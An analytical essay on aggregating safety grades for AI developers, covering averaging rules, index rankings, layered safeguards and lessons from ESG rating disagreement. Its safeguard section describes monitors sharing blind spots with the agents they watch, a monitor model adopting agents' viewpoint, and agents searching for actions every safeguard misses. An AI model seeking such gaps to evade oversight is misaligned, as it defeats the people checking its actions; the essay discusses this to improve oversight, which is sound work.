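Suppose one developer gets grades of 3, 3, 3 and 0.5 out of 4 in four areas, while another gets 2.2 in all of them. The first developer has the higher average, 2.38 compared with 2.2. But it has the lower geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four grades, at 1.92 compared with 2.2.

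| Developer | Grades | Average | Geometric mean | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 3, 3, 3, 0.5 | 2.38 | 1.92 | 0.5 |
| Even | 2.2, 2.2, 2.2, 2.2 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.2 |

The uneven developer wins on the average and loses on the other two. None of these rules is right for every risk.

Averaging works when the harms are separate and add up. For example, a company might leak private data through one product and produce unlabelled fake images with another. If the two harms are about equally serious, better performance on one makes up for worse performance on the other.

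Using the worst grade as the overall grade makes sense when any single failure is enough to cause a disaster. For example, excellent filters on a public chatbot can't compensate for poor protection of the model's weights. Attackers also look for the weakest point, so the average quality of the defences matters less against them than against accidents.

The geometric mean suits a chain of steps in which each one multiplies the value of the others. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions, but staff act on only 10% of its alarms. Together they stop 9% of dangerous actions. If both rates were 50%, they would stop 25%, even though the average rate is 50% in both cases. Letter grades aren't percentages, so a geometric mean of grades reflects this effect only roughly. It also drops to zero if any grade is zero.

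The choice of rule affects how companies rank in the AI Safety Index. The geometric means of the published letter grades for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are 2.45, 2.05 and 1.87, which puts them in the same order as their averages do. Ranked by worst grade, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+ and Google DeepMind follows with a D. The other six companies each have at least one F, so they tie for last place, even though Meta's average is higher than Mistral's.

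Those three leaders score worst on Existential Safety. A reader who worries mainly about controlling future systems would find little reason in the index to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI. Someone choosing a chatbot for a school would care more about Current Harms, where Anthropic has a clear lead.

### Safeguards that back each other up

Some strengths can fully offset a weakness. If two safeguards each have a chance to stop the same dangerous action, it gets through only if both miss it. Suppose agents make 1,000 dangerous attempts, and an automated monitor and a separate human review each miss 100 of them. If the misses are independent, the review misses a tenth of the 100 attempts that got past the monitor, so ten get past both, a combined failure rate of 1%.

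But the two safeguards might miss exactly the same 100 attempts, in which case 10% still get through and the second safeguard adds nothing. They might also never miss the same attempt, in which case none get through. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts could therefore together miss anywhere from zero to 10%.

Safeguards often share blind spots. Human reviewers who read only what the monitor flags will miss whatever the monitor misses. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may reason in the same way. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw something similar: GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was analysing. An agent trying to avoid detection may also search for actions that all the safeguards miss.

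A developer that claims a combined rate of 1% should have tested both safeguards on the same attempts and counted how many got past both. If it reports only the separate rates, a cautious reader should assume the combined rate could be as high as 10%.

### Why raters disagree

Investors have long used ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance record, known as ESG ratings, and the agencies that produce them often disagree about the same company. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, studied the ratings of six prominent agencies, including MSCI, Sustainalytics and S&P Global. They sorted the agencies' different indicators into a common set of categories and then divided the disagreement into three parts:

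- Scope, or which topics an agency covers, accounted for 38%.
- Measurement, or how an agency judges a given topic, accounted for 56%.
- Weight, or how much each topic counts towards the total, accounted for 6%.

These figures might not carry over to AI safety, but similar disagreements are easy to find. The AI Safety Index covers nearly everything from watermarks to military contracts, while METR's Frontier Risk Report covers agents that act against their developers. If the two seem to disagree about a company, the likely reason is scope. Assessors can also measure the same topic differently. One might judge whistleblower protection by reading the policy and another by asking former employees what happened to them, and Meta would do much better with the first.

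People often argue about the weights in a rating, perhaps because weights are easy to see and change. The ESG study suggests that they would usually do better to ask what each assessor measured and how. The rule for combining grades can still matter. The low figure for weights describes how much the agencies' choice of weights contributed to their disagreement, and switching from the average to the worst grade is a much bigger change than modestly adjusting the weights.

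Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced how it measured particular categories. Someone who thinks of Anthropic as the careful company might read an ambiguous passage generously in its safety framework and harshly in xAI's. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index knew which company they were grading, so the same effect may have influenced their grades.

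An assessor can reduce the rater effect by grading all the companies on one topic before moving to the next. Different people can grade different topics, and someone can remove the companies' names from documents where practical. Two people can also score the same items independently and publish how often they agreed, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments.

### Should anyone give an overall verdict?

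Some people would object to combining such different things into a single verdict. A developer's handling of bioweapon risk and its treatment of whistleblowers have no common unit, so any total depends on somebody's values. A total can also hide the most important fact. METR similarly avoided ranking companies in its Frontier Risk Report.

It is also hard to check whether an overall verdict was right. A credit rating predicts whether a borrower will repay, and eventually we learn whether they did. Berg (2025) notes that ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome of this kind, so disagreement persists. Verdicts on AI safety have the same problem, and for the worst risks we would not want to wait for the outcome.

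If customers relied on one safety grade, AI developers would also have a strong incentive to work on whatever raised it. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) raise a similar concern about standardising ESG ratings, which they oppose because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate and researchers would have less reason to improve.

These are good reasons to distrust a single all-purpose grade, but not to avoid reaching conclusions. A hospital has to decide whether to buy a system, an insurer has to set a price, and a regulator with few inspectors has to decide which company to visit first. If the assessor doesn't combine the evidence for them, they will do it themselves, probably with less knowledge and more reliance on the company's reputation. Berg, Jay and colleagues also find that ESG scores contain useful information despite the noise, especially about stock returns.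 That is only mildly encouraging for AI safety, which has nothing like stock returns to test the scores against.

The best compromise is to judge a developer for a particular decision and a particular risk. The assessor should report any weakness that could cause a disaster by itself before giving a total score, so that high marks elsewhere don't hide it. If another reasonable scoring rule would change the order of two companies, the assessor should say so and not rank them.

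An insurer that covers damage by runaway agents might learn that 55% to 65% of the expected evidence about the invented developer is favourable, and that nobody on night duty has the authority to stop a test. It could refuse cover until the developer gives someone that authority, and set the price after seeing the last two items of evidence.
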